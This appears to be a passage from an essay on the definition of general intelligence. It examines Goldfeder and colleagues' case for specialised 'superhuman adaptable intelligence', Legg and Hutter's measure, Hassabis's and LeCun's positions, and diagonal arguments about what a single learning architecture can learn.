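LeCun also co-wrote a longer version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must be able to do its tasks straight away or only to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

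They then require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They find fault with all the popular definitions they examine, including these:

| Source of the definition | What an intelligent or general system does | Main fault, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible |
| Chollet | Acquires skills efficiently | Not consistent |
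| Hassabis | Does nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent |
| OpenAI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable |

The charge of inconsistency depends on the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition limited to human tasks isn't general, so it contradicts its own name. But a general store doesn't sell everything, and its name doesn't mislead anyone. They expect this reply and answer that the wording matters when a whole field takes its goal from it, because someone who believes that humans are general may aim only to copy humans. This is a good reason to look for another name, but it doesn't make Hassabis's definition incoherent.

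Critics of Legg and Hutter's measure object that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. The definition doesn't require any system to do so, and it can still compare two systems that fall far short. Similarly, the Kelvin scale is useful even though nothing can be cooled to absolute zero. The critics' complaint that the measure is hard to turn into a test is fairer, and Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged this difficulty.

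Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* in place of AGI. A system with this intelligence is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks.

Learning speed is easy to measure for one task, but a general measure needs weights for tasks, just as Legg and Hutter's score does. Suppose one system learns chess in 1 hour and cooking in 100, while another takes 10 hours for each. If both tasks count equally, the second is faster, averaging 10 hours against 50.5. If chess gets 95% of the weight, the first is faster, averaging about 6 hours against 10. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but leave that word undefined. They say the choice of definition hardly affects their argument,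 but it does affect the measurement.

### Do specialists always win?

The paper also argues for specialisation. AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. Training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each of them if they compete for the same parameters. Some large models avoid this by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be done by separate AI systems.

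Goldfeder and colleagues also give a general argument. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This is true of an even split, but a system could instead spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on. More importantly, the argument assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, although they grant that related tasks can help each other.

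The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a good example of how learning something that many tasks share saves effort. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, two people move to a new town. Alice, the specialist, memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere. In a town with 100 destinations there are 9,900 possible one-way trips, and one map covers them all.

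According to the supplement, generality "admits of degrees". Deep Blue could play only chess. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, and a later version of its algorithm also broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games, but it still couldn't fetch milk from a shop. Humans can do that, and by building machines they have also learned to fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale. Neither humans nor these programs are universal, but they clearly differ in how much they can learn to do.

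This seems a better description than either "general" or "specialised" alone. Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that the newer game-playing methods also exploit strong structure in their tasks. That is true, but the difference can still be one of degree, because those methods need less structure than Deep Blue did.

According to the supplement, there is no mature formal theory of generality and no agreed way to quantify it. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't quite measure generality, because it combines breadth with ability. A specialist that excels in one heavily weighted environment can outscore an agent that does modestly well in many.

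### One word, four claims

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) suggests a way to approach such arguments. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a precise definition of an everyday idea is more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. Chen judges six definitions of intelligence by Carnap's four criteria: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. The six include reward maximisation, learning efficiency and the ability to predict. Chen prefers prediction, but adds that an intelligent system must also be able to benefit from its predictions. This is close to LeCun's view that intelligence means predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan.

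Carnap's work on probability is even more relevant. He found that scholars who seemed to disagree about what probability is were often talking about two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. The people arguing about general intelligence have at least four claims in mind:

| Claim | Is it true? | Who needs it? |
|---|---|---|
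| One agent is near-optimal in every environment | No | Nobody in this dispute |
| One agent has a high weighted average over all environments | A matter of degree, once someone has fixed the weights | Legg and Hutter, and Genewein and colleagues |
| One architecture can learn any computable task, given enough data, time and memory | No if it must learn unaided, yes if someone may program it | Hassabis |
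| One agent covers what humans do | A matter of degree | Most people who talk about AGI, and Goldfeder and colleagues |

The two-door example rules out an agent that is near-optimal in every environment, since whichever door it picks is the wrong one in some environment. Even if we don't count mistakes the agent can't undo, every computable agent fails in its diagonal environment. LeCun is right that nothing is general in this sense. But Hassabis doesn't claim this kind of generality, since he granted that finite systems have to specialise.

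### A high average is also a kind of specialisation

Legg and Hutter's score places every agent on a scale. Genewein and colleagues use this scale to think about progress beyond human-level AI, with AIXI at the top as a limit that no real system can reach. They point out that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with an architecture together with its training method, over a whole lifetime of learning. A finished language model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. A more specialised method could still outperform AIXI on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set grows towards all computable tasks.

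Both sides can be right. A specialist can win at protein folding, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, even if its advantage disappears over a broad enough range of tasks, as Genewein and colleagues argue. The theory doesn't establish whether the tasks people care about are broad enough for that to happen.

An agent with a high average can also be a specialist, because a high average reflects skill in the environments that the weights favour. A reference machine that favoured human problems, for example, would give a high score to an agent that specialised in them.

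### What can one architecture learn?

Hassabis's claim about architectures can mean two things. The weaker reading is that, for every computable task, some lesson would enable the system to do it. The stronger reading is that a single system works out every computable task from observation, without a teacher.

The weaker reading is true of anything programmable, given unlimited memory, because the lesson can be a program for the task. It is true of a phone, and of a person with enough paper who can follow the eight instructions of the programming language BF, even without understanding what the program is for. Goldfeder and colleagues say it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program apart from limits of memory. But it seems safe to grant that they are in the undemanding sense that a person can follow a program's instructions on paper.

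Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions before it moves. Carlsen could follow the same program on paper, but at one position per minute he would need 190 years for that move. He can play as well as the computer in the Turing machine sense, which ignores time limits, but he would run out of time in a real game. Hassabis is talking about what brains can do without such limits and LeCun about what they can do in practice, and both are right. But if programmability were enough for general intelligence, every phone would be generally intelligent, so programmability can't be what makes brains remarkable.

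The stronger reading is false by the diagonal argument. For any computable learner $L$ that predicts the next bit, whatever its rules for improving itself, there is a computable sequence on which $L$ is always wrong.

Hassabis allows for more time, memory and data, but none of these would help $L$. The sequence's program runs a copy of $L$ and can wait for it to finish, however long it takes. Extra memory is blank, so it contains no information about the sequence, and $L$ only makes more mistakes as it receives more data from the sequence.

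A teacher could help by giving $L$ the program for the sequence, but then the teacher has supplied the solution. This satisfies only the weaker reading, because there is a lesson for each sequence but no single lesson that covers them all.

A system may be able to represent a function without being able to learn it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that the success of neural networks is often misleadingly explained by their ability to approximate any function, since histograms can do the same. A histogram with narrow enough bars can follow almost any curve, but it can't predict the height of a bar with no data in it.

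A system that can represent many rules still needs a reason to prefer one to another, for example to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 rather than 58. A thought experiment in the same work shows that evolution can't supply such a preference from nothing. In a population where every possible rule is equally common, a creature survives each day only if its rule gives the right answer to that day's question. The creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, because their rules are still spread evenly over all the possible answers. Real evolution began with chemistry that made some rules more common than others. The need for a prior preference supports LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised, but it also means that any system that can learn is specialised in this sense.

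There is a wide range between following a program and learning everything unaided. Some learners need a complete program, and others need only a few hints or examples. A person can start playing chess after hearing the rules, while Deep Blue needed programmers to specify how to play. We learn more about a system from how much help it needs than from whether its architecture is universal in principle.

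### Covering what humans do

None of these impossibility results rules out a machine that can do everything people do. People already do these tasks without being able to handle every computable environment. Anyone describing such a machine still has to specify which people it should match, on which tasks and how well.

Genewein and colleagues show how much these details matter. Their human-level AGI only has to match a median person, while their artificial superintelligence has to beat large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The human standard rises as people gain new technology. In the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues compare the system with tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably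 outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time.

LeCun's denial of general intelligence is compatible with all of this. The replacement he and his co-authors propose would have to be able to learn to beat people at every human task, which is more than most definitions of AGI require, although it wouldn't have to master them all at once. He disagrees with Hassabis here about which methods will work and how soon.

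Hassabis and LeCun were not always far apart on how close current AI is to human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in January that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. By May, according to The Decoder, he thought it possible within five years, while LeCun continued to say that current AI isn't intelligent.

LeCun criticizes today's language models partly because small errors add up. If a model gets each symbol wrong with probability $e$, the chance that $n$ symbols in a row are all correct is $(1-e)^n$. With one error in 10,000 symbols, the chance of a flawless text of 500,000 symbols is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Yet Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The formula applies only if nobody fixes mistakes, but an AI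 agent can test its code and repair it.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, took a middle position in May. He said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The claim about breakthroughs is already out of date, because AI has constructed a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues cite this result, but they also list continual learning as a clear weakness of current models, so the claim about learning still has some force. How much this weakness matters depends on the definition of AGI. It could be minor if a system only has to do what people do, but it is serious if the system has to keep learning new things.
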